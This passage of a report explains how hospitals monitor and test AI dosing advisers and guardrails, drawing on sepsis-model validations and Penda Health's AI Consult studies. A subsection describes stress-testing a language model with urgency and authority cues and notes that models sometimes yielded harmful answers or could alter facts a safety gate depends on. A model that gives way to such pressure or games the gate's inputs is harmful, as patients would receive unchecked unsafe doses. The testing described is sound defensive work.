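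*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, describes the same tradeoff. A good alarm limit gives a long average wait before a false alarm and a short one before a true alarm. A limit that works in one place may fail in another. When Roy and colleagues monitored fairness in simulated patients, a limit tuned on one group did not transfer to others.

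False alarms add up across charts. A hospital that ran 20 independent charts, each with a false alarm every 72 weeks, would have to investigate one every three or four weeks. Alert fatigue could then affect the monitoring team as well as the clinicians. Known patterns, such as a rise in overrides whenever new doctors start, can also trigger alarms. Feng and colleagues suggest charting the difference between the observed rate and the rate expected at that time of year.

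The hospital can detect a guardrail that has stopped firing by adding up *k* − *x* instead of *x* − *k*. If the gate normally holds the second dose in 10% of orders, *k* could be 0.05. After the faulty update to the date stamps, the share of doses held would fall towards zero, and *S* would rise by up to 0.05 a week.

### Alerts that prevent what they predict

Alerts that help patients can make a model look less accurate. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 100 would deteriorate without extra care. Among the other 900, 20 will deteriorate. If staff respond to the alerts and prevent 20 cases, only 20 of the 100 patients with alerts deteriorate. The model is as good as before, but the share of alerts that look correct falls from 40% to 20%, and the share of deteriorating patients it appears to catch falls from 67% to 50%.

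Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated how treatment prompted by alerts distorts a model's measured performance in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts increased the probability of treatment by 0.16, the measured share of alerts that were correct was off by about 65% of its true value, and the measured share of cases caught was off by about 40%. A hospital that relied on these figures might retrain or withdraw a model that was helping.

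Withholding alerts from a random group of patients would show how accurate the model is, but this becomes hard to justify once clinicians rely on the alerts. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and use that estimate to correct the accuracy figures. This worked in their simulations, but it requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and no one can fully test whether that estimate accounts for every difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient.

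*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients while maintaining good discrimination. If a model predicts that a patient will die despite intensive care, and doctors withhold that care because of the prediction, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction. The hospital therefore also needs to check what treatment patients received after each prediction and how they fared.

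### What an override rate can and can't show

Override rates are easier to collect than outcomes, but a low rate can mean that the advice is good or that clinicians accept it without checking. Suppose two wards each receive 100 recommendations, of which five are wrong. Both wards would have an override rate of 5% if one rejected the five wrong recommendations and the other rejected five correct ones and accepted all the errors.

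To tell justified overrides from mistaken ones, a pharmacist could review a random sample of accepted and overridden recommendations without knowing which were which. The hospital could then calculate how often clinicians reject wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

Logs of the electronic record can also help, because they show what clinicians looked at after the recommendation appeared. If clinicians open the laboratory results before 60% of acceptances on quiet shifts but only 15% on crowded ones, they may be checking recommendations less carefully on crowded shifts, even if the override rate is steady. But a clinician who didn't open the results may have seen them earlier or heard them from a nurse.

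A rise in overrides is just as ambiguous. The model may have become worse, the guideline may have changed while the rule stayed the same, or clinicians may have become better at spotting errors, which would be good news. Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend examining override patterns by user group, which could show whether the change comes from one team or from everyone.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

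The Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic first released in 2018, is the best-known example of a tool that performed poorly in hospitals already using it. The validation described earlier, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis patients, was one of several with poor results. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the AUC in external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

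Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that one cause of the poor results was the use of antibiotics as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could partly repeat a doctor's suspicion. The poor results could reflect either drift or a model that fit a hospital badly from the first day. Local monitoring could have revealed the problem in either case.

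In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 emergency and inpatient visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version did better than the old one at every site. An audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no major differences beyond those that followed each group's underlying sepsis rate.

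The results still varied a lot between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 on a scale from 0 to 100, while Emory Healthcare needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. Staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours, although silencing repeat alerts would reduce the total.

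The second version also depends on a blood count. Without one, its scores in the first hour are unreliable, so the study's reported accuracy excludes patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. These patients, who may be among the most urgent, made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

The study may also overstate accuracy because its definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can lead a doctor to order both. This reason is the opposite of the one Ansari and colleagues describe. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version went live, which makes a large effect less likely. The data came from the period immediately after each launch, so they can't show whether the model stays accurate. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version by August 2025, and more than 100 still used the original.

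### Responses to an alarm

Monitoring protects patients only if someone acts on the results. Kopanitsa argues that each signal should trigger a response the hospital has chosen in advance. The table shows one way to arrange these responses by severity.

| Response | When to use it | Enoxaparin example |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | A signal has changed, but nothing suggests that patients are in danger | Overrides reach 30%, and a pharmacist reviews a sample |
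| Narrow the scope | The problem affects a group or task that staff can identify | The laboratory feed is slow, so the adviser stops giving doses to patients without a kidney result |
| Suspend | Serious harm is possible, or nobody can say who is affected | The gate no longer holds second doses, so the hospital turns the adviser off |
| Return to a manual process | The repair will take more than a short time | Clinicians use a dosing chart, and a pharmacist checks each treatment-dose order |

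An investigation should begin with the data. If the number of missing inputs rose on the day of a laboratory update, the update is probably the cause, and retraining the model would be a mistake. Feng and colleagues recommend a cause-and-effect diagram, which groups possible causes of a decline in performance by whether the outcomes, the inputs or the relationship between them changed.

A drop in measured accuracy is usually a reason to investigate before suspending the system, because it may mean that the alerts are preventing harm. A broken guardrail can justify suspending the system sooner, because clinicians may be relying on a check that no longer works, and the hospital can confirm the fault in minutes with a test order.

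Someone on duty at night needs the authority to suspend the system without waiting for a committee. Turning it back on can be slower and should follow a retest. The hospital should also be able to switch off the model and the gate separately, so that if the model gives bad advice, a working gate can keep checking the orders that clinicians write themselves.

The manual process needs preparation too. Clinicians who have used the adviser for two years may be slow to calculate a dose without it, and the pharmacists may not have time for the extra checks. A short planned shutdown on a quiet day would reveal such problems. Few published studies describe what hospitals did after they found a decline, as Kopanitsa notes, so there is little evidence on which responses work best.

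### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will legally require some of these practices for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

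Article 26 covers deployers, which include hospitals. They must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk
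- report serious incidents
- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise

These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include emergency patient triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices that need an outside assessment. A triage tool and a dosing adviser in the same emergency department could therefore have different deadlines.

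The Act doesn't specify which signals a hospital should chart or how large a change should count as a risk. Its minimum period for keeping logs may also be too short for the monitoring described here. In Kopanitsa's study, the largest declines in calibration came after month six. A hospital that deleted its logs at six months would have lost the early records it needed for comparison.

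## Testing guardrails before and during use

Monitoring finds a faulty guardrail only after it has failed on real patients. A hospital can find many faults earlier by testing in stages, starting where a mistake can't hurt anyone.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Which failures need a control and a test | How often they happen |
| Test cases | Whether the rules give the intended answer | Problems that nobody wrote a case for |
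| Injected faults | Whether the system fails safely | Which faults will occur |
| Model runs with pressure cues | Whether wording changes the advice | How clinicians respond to the advice |
| Timed simulation | How often hurried clinicians catch errors | What they do when nobody is watching |
| Silent mode | How the system runs on live data | Whether anyone acts on its warnings |
| Limited release | How clinicians use it | Its effect on patients |
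| Controlled trial | Whether patients do better | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

Xu and colleagues would let a system move to the next phase only if it meets preset criteria, has named clinical and technical owners, and can be returned to its previous version. They add that success in silent mode does not by itself justify showing the output to clinicians.

### Hazard analysis

A hazard analysis lists the ways a system could harm a patient and works back to the causes. For the enoxaparin adviser, the team can ask at each step, from reading the record to giving the injection, what could go wrong, how badly it would hurt the patient, and which control would catch it. Every hazard needs at least one test. The list should include delayed treatment as well as overdose, because a gate designed only to prevent overdose could block orders that patients need.

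The guardrail can also create hazards. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, uses a language model called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes and warn them of possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault Penda found in testing. If a warning about an earlier step appeared while a clinician was typing, acknowledging the warning triggered a check of the unfinished notes, which could produce another warning. A list of clinical harms would probably have missed this loop, so the analysis also needs the engineers who know what triggers each check.

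### Cases to block and cases to pass

A gate that blocks every order will pass any test that contains only dangerous orders. Wu and colleagues, who designed ClinGuard, cite an earlier system that monitored messages between AI agents and intercepted all 162 staged attacks. The test included no harmless messages, so how often the system would block them is unknown.

Pairs of cases that differ in one fact are especially useful because they show whether the gate responds to that fact. The cases below are for a 92 kg patient with no contraindications.

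| Order | Creatinine clearance | Recorded urgency | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 mg every 12 hours | No result | Likely embolism, delayed scan | Warn, allow the first dose, hold the second |
| 92 mg every 12 hours | No result | None | Escalate |
| 138 mg every 24 hours | No result | Likely embolism, delayed scan | Block, and offer 92 mg now |
| 92 mg every 12 hours | 30 mL/min | Either | Allow |
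| 92 mg every 12 hours | 29 mL/min | Either | Block, and show the once-daily dose |

The last two rows test the boundary, where a programmer could easily write "30 or below" instead of "below 30". Someone other than the rule's author should work out the expected results from the label and the guideline, because an author who misread the label would make the same mistake in the test.

Zheng and colleagues also suggest running each set of rules on past patients' records and comparing versions. A badly written rule would then produce a measurable rate of false refusals or false permits. The records show only what clinicians did, which was not always right, so a clinician has to judge the cases where the gate and the record disagree.

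### Precision, false blocks and residual error

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% of them, or 50, are wrong. The guardrail flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. It therefore raises 40 justified flags and 47.5 false ones on average, so about 46% of its flags are right. This share is the guardrail's precision. If *p* is the error rate, *s* the share of errors flagged and *f* the share of correct recommendations flagged,

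precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If a better model reduces the error rate to 1%, precision falls to about 14%, even though the guardrail hasn't changed. Clinicians would see fewer flags, but a much larger share would be false. If each flag blocks the order, the 5% false-flag rate is also the rate of unnecessary delays, so testers should record how many minutes each false block adds.

The guardrail misses 10 of the 50 errors. If clinicians catch 60% of those, four errors remain, or 0.4% of all recommendations. If they catch only 20%, eight remain, or 0.8%. The 20% catch rate is realistic when the guardrail and the clinician miss the same cases, for example because both rely on a record that omits a drug from another hospital. Testers therefore have to measure the clinicians' catch rate on errors that the guardrail misses. A rate measured on all errors will usually be too high, since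 it includes the obvious ones.

The rate at which clinicians catch harmful advice can be low in real use. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from Penda's clinics from July to September 2024. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. Clinicians kept out the other 48, or about 42%, but they left their notes unchanged in 62% of all encounters, so they may have avoided some harmful advice by ignoring the tool rather than by spotting the errors.

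The calculation also assumes that every justified flag leads to a correction. If clinicians dismiss a quarter of the 40 justified flags, another 10 errors get through, and the residual rate rises from 0.4% to 1.4%. A perfect detector would lower that rate only to 1.25% if clinicians still dismissed a quarter of its flags. In this example, getting clinicians to act on the existing flags would prevent far more errors than improving the detector.

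### The rule of three

Testers often want to claim that a dangerous failure is rare because they have never seen one. How much a clean record proves depends on the number of tests. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

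By the rule of three, a team needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,750 tests. The 162 intercepted attacks show only that the miss rate for similar attacks is probably below 1.9%.

Repeated runs of one case are not independent tests. If a team runs 300 cases ten times each, it has 3,000 outputs, but they carry much less information than 3,000 different cases. With *N* outputs, *m* runs per case and a correlation of *ρ* between runs of the same case, the effective number of tests is roughly

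*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

With *ρ* = 0.8, the 3,000 outputs provide about as much information as 366 independent tests, and the upper bound is about 0.8% instead of 0.1%. Even unlimited repeats would raise the equivalent number of tests only to 375, so the team has to write more cases to tighten the bound.

The rule of three also accounts only for sampling error. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases early in the use of AI Consult's first version. One had too little documentation to assess, and the team found no unsafe advice in the other 99, which gives an upper bound of about 3% on the rate of unsafe advice. The later review of 1,469 records found harmful advice in 7.8%. If that had been the true rate during the audit, the chance of finding no harmful advice in 99 cases would have been about 1 in 3,000. More plausibly, the two groups of reviewers had different standards for harm,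 or the cases or software had changed. A larger audit using the quality team's standard might have given a tighter bound that was still wrong.

### Injected faults

Test cases check the gate when its data and software are working. The team then breaks things deliberately in a copy of the system.

| Injected fault | Safe response |
|---|---|
| The kidney result is missing | Follow the rule for a missing result |
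| Last year's result appears with its true date | Treat the result as missing |
| Last year's result appears with today's date | Compare the date with the laboratory's own record |
| The order and the open chart belong to different patients | Block the order before any other check |
| The guardrail service is down or too slow | Withhold the model's draft, tell the clinician, and keep ordinary ordering available |

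The enoxaparin gate would fail the test with the false date, which tells the hospital to add a check somewhere else.

When the guardrail service is down, blocking every enoxaparin order would delay treatment, while releasing the model's drafts would expose patients to unchecked advice. The response in the table avoids both problems. Testers should also combine faults, such as a failed laboratory feed on a night when the on-call pharmacist doesn't answer, because one backup may depend on another that has also failed.

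Clinicians should also be able to see when the checker has crashed. AI Consult shows a green tick when it has run and found no concern. Penda added the tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear, but the tick also helps them notice when no check has taken place.

### Model runs with urgency and authority cues

Next, the team tests the language model and the gate together. It writes several versions of each request with the same clinical facts: one neutral, one that mentions the crowded department, and one that claims the consultant has approved the dose. Some of the pressured requests should be correct, such as an impatient demand for the first 92 mg injection, and refusing them also counts as a failure.

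Each version needs several runs, because the models in the obedience study sometimes gave a safe answer in one run and a harmful one in the next. For a dangerous request, the team can count the case as a failure if any run fails.

The team should count failures both in the model's drafts and in what passes the gate. If urgency makes the model draft more 138 mg doses but the gate blocks them all, the gate is working. But urgency could also lead the model to change the facts that the gate uses. If the model could record a likely embolism and a delayed scan itself, a request that merely sounded urgent might trigger the enoxaparin exception. The test should confirm that only a clinician can enter those facts.

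Scripted tests can cover thousands of cases, but testers write the arguments for overriding the guardrail in advance, whereas a real clinician can invent a new one after each refusal.

### Simulation against the clock

Clinicians then use the system on invented patients in a training copy of the record, with a time limit and realistic interruptions. The researchers plant errors of the kind the gate misses and count how many the clinicians catch. The same clinicians should also work through similar cases without a time limit, to show the effect of time pressure. Researchers should also record how long a correct urgent dose takes, because a team could catch more errors by delaying everyone's treatment.

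Deciding how often to plant errors is hard. If half the recommendations are wrong, participants soon become suspicious and check everything. Planting one error in 20 matches the 5% rate in the earlier example, but measuring a 60% catch rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 planted errors, or about 1,840 case reviews at that rate. A hospital that can't run that many reviews could plant errors at a higher rate and treat the measured catch rate as an optimistic estimate.

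Even a realistic error rate leaves some bias, since participants know that someone is watching and that no patient will be hurt.

### Silent mode

In silent mode, the system processes live patient data, but the clinicians giving care don't see its output. In the design by Xu and colleagues, this stage records which guardrails fired, whether the necessary data arrived, where the system would have escalated, and how often it disagreed with clinicians. It also tests whether the answers arrive fast enough to be useful.

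If the enoxaparin adviser received 50 requests a day, silent mode would take 60 days to collect 3,000. Reviewers need to check unflagged recommendations as well as flagged ones, because the unflagged ones include the missed errors. In the example above, about 912 of every 1,000 recommendations are unflagged, and 10 of those are wrong. A sample of 100 unflagged recommendations would contain about one error, far too few to estimate the miss rate.

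When Penda gave half its clinicians AI Consult, it ran the same checks in silent mode for the other half, storing the results without showing them. At first, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning. Without the hidden results, Penda would not have known that clinicians who could see the warnings were doing little better than those who couldn't.

Hidden results can also create a duty to act. Staff filed five safety reports about patients in the silent group, and in three of these cases a visible warning might have prevented the lapse if the clinician had followed it. One patient, a young adult with chest pain, died after the hidden system had raised several red warnings.

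Before silent mode starts, a hospital should decide whether someone will watch the output and when that person may intervene. If staff pass on every warning, the test is no longer silent, and clinicians receive advice that nobody has validated. A reasonable compromise is for a senior clinician to review warnings of immediate danger and contact the treating team if a warning seems right. This takes staff time, but without it the hospital may discover from its log, after a patient has died, that the system had given a warning that could have prevented the death.

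### Limited release at Penda Health

AI Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the notes whenever a clinician finished entering the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or drugs. A green result meant no concerns. A yellow result showed a bell that the clinician could open or ignore. A red result opened a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge, but this was a soft stop because they could then continue without changing anything. Because the tool checked the clinician's decisions rather than another model's advice, it provides only indirect evidence about a gate on a model's drafts.

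Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to use the tool from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The first month, an induction period, revealed problems that earlier testing had missed. The tool slowed down as more clinicians used it, until engineers reduced the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already collected the drugs, so the warnings came too late. Another clinician complained that a red warning had marked treatment as incomplete after a single immediate dose. An enoxaparin gate could make the same mistake with an urgent first injection.

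On 1 March, Penda began an active rollout. Colleagues coached clinicians on using the tool, and managers told each clinician how often they left red warnings unresolved and how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the silent group. Clinicians also triggered fewer red warnings on their first attempt, which suggests that they learned from earlier ones.

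The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. Without knowing which clinicians had the tool, 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits. The table shows how much lower the error rate was in the AI Consult group, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | Induction period | Active rollout |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
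| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

During the active rollout, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%, so they were still very common by the raters' standard.

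Korom and colleagues credit the active rollout with much of the improvement. It probably helped, because a warning that nobody acts on can't prevent an error. But engineers had also made the tool faster and more reliable by then, and the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap. The study can't separate the effects of coaching and better software.

The ratings have limits too. Physicians judged the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the gain may reflect better documentation instead of better care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

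Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment warning, 54% of those that ended with yellow, and 34% of those that ended with green. A green tick didn't mean the treatment was right. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour, so that part of the guardrail gave clinicians almost no useful information.

Using AI Consult made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it. An emergency department might not have time for longer visits.

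The study found no clear benefit in patient outcomes. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour after a visit can also be a misleading measure of quality. Patients who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had expected a prescription.

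No safety report found that the tool's advice had created a new risk. But in one case, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool had raised red warnings that recommended oxygen. This happened early in the induction period, when red warnings did not reliably appear on the screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. A hospital has to test both that the software produces the warning and that the warning reaches the user.

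### The randomised trial of AI Consult

A later trial at Penda, published on 26 June 2026, used patient outcomes as its main measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted treatment failures within 14 days, including returns with unresolved symptoms, unplanned moves to higher-level care, and safety events such as missed diagnoses. The main result was negative, although NIHR Birmingham BRC's headline was *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

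Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, which is possible because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The trial doesn't establish that the tool reduces treatment failure, but it makes a large reduction unlikely.

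The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. They report that detecting modest differences in rare events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients. No serious adverse event appeared to result from the tool. By the rule of three, 4,693 patients without such an event give an upper bound on its rate of about 1 in 1,560. The bound is closer to 1 in 1,000 after applying the allowance in the trial's sample-size calculation for the tendency of patients of the same clinician to have similar results. The researchers call the tool safe in the abstract, but warn in the discussion that the trial provides little information about rare harms.

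Experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They rated about 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts judged the decision to follow or ignore the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. As in the worked example, clinicians' responses to the warnings seem to have been a bigger problem than the warnings.

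Unlike Penda's earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to follow the tool, which may have reduced the tool's effect. The tool improved the notes. In 2,000 reviewed encounters, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. The better notes did not lead to a measurable improvement for patients within two weeks.

The trial excluded patients who needed immediate emergency stabilisation or referral, so it can't show whether a similar tool would help or delay someone with a suspected clot in the lung. It also tested the model, warnings and screen as one package. To measure the effect of a gate alone, researchers would have to give both groups the same adviser and vary only the gate, for example by comparing a hard stop with a soft one. They would also need a plan to end the trial early, because the hard-stop trial in Philadelphia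 delayed treatment for four patients.

Kirchhoff and colleagues point to reporting guidelines for these later stages: DECIDE-AI for early evaluation in clinics, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols and CONSORT-AI for trial results. The guidelines help readers judge a study, but a trial can follow them fully and still find that the system performs badly.

### Which designs have reached patients

Most of the guardrail designs published in 2026 are at a much earlier stage than AI Consult. For example, in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026) propose agents that monitor kidney patients and coordinate their care within fixed safety limits. They recommend judging these agents by time to action, clinician oversight, safety and patient outcomes, but they haven't tested one.

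| Design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI Consult | Live care, including a randomised trial |
| ClinGuard, by Wu and colleagues | Past hospital records, not live care |
| SLEEC enforcement, by De Sanctis and colleagues | Simulated conditions, and one rule on a real robot |
| SARC, by Besanson | A simulated purchasing task |
| Dosing specification, by Kumar and Jha | A worked illustration, with no measured results |
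| Clinical Harness, by Xu and colleagues | A specification, with no test |
| Constraint-first runtime, by Zheng and colleagues | A proposal, with no working system |
| Kidney-care agents, by Thongprayoon and colleagues | A conceptual roadmap, with no test |

Software tests alone can establish some properties of these designs, such as whether the code blocks an order for 138 mg when the limit is 92 mg. A clinical trial is needed to find out whether patients do better when the code blocks the order, because that depends on how often the rule is wrong and what the clinician does next.

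### Retesting after a change

Test results apply only to the version tested. Xu and colleagues propose giving the system a new version number whenever its model, prompt, knowledge base or rules change, and identifying everything that depends on the changed part before release. ClinGuard's design requires each update to pass regression tests, which repeat old cases to check that they still work, and then undergo a review in silent mode.

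| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model | All test cases, the pressure runs, the measurement of residual error, and silent mode |
| The prompt or safety reminder | All test cases and the pressure runs |
| A rule or threshold | The hazard analysis for that rule, cases to block and pass, and past orders |
| A data source | The fault tests and a short period of silent mode |
| The screen, staffing or workflow | The timed simulation and a limited release |

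A model that makes fewer errors can still make the whole system less safe. Suppose the old model makes 40 dose errors and 10 omissions in 1,000 recommendations. The gate catches 95% of the dose errors and 20% of the omissions, so 10 errors get past it. The new model makes only 10 dose errors but 15 omissions. That is half as many errors in total, but 12.5 get past the gate because more of them are omissions, which it rarely catches. Although the gate is unchanged, testing it with the old model wouldn't reveal this problem.

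AI Consult is designed so that Penda can easily replace GPT-4o with another model. However, the trial tested one release of GPT-4o with one set of instructions, so its results may not apply if either changes. A hospital that buys its model from a vendor should insist on a fixed version and notice of any change, or it may unknowingly be using an untested system.

Test cases become less informative when developers use them to tune the prompt, because the system can improve on those cases without improving on others. The hospital should keep some cases hidden from the developers and replace them regularly.

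### Results that should stop a release

The hospital should decide which results will stop a release before it sees any results, when nobody has a launch date to defend. For the enoxaparin adviser, these could include:

- The gate releases an order for the wrong patient or one with a known absolute contraindication.
- The model's draft reaches the clinician while the guardrail service is down.
- The gate holds up a correct urgent first dose for longer than the clinical lead has agreed.
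- The upper bound on serious uncaught errors is above the agreed limit.
- Staff can't switch the adviser off and return to manual ordering.

The fourth item uses the upper bound because a small test can have no failures by luck. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000, having no failures in 300 tests isn't enough, since the true failure rate could still be 1%. The hospital would have to run more tests or release the adviser only with a pharmacist checking every recommendation.

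A single failure in the first three items should stop the release, because it shows that the gate doesn't work as intended. After the repair, the team should repeat all the tests, since a change that stops one wrong order can also block a correct one.

Someone must still have the power to stop the tool after its release begins. In the AI Consult trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. A hospital can arrange a similar early review for a limited release, conducted by people who don't answer to the team that built the tool.
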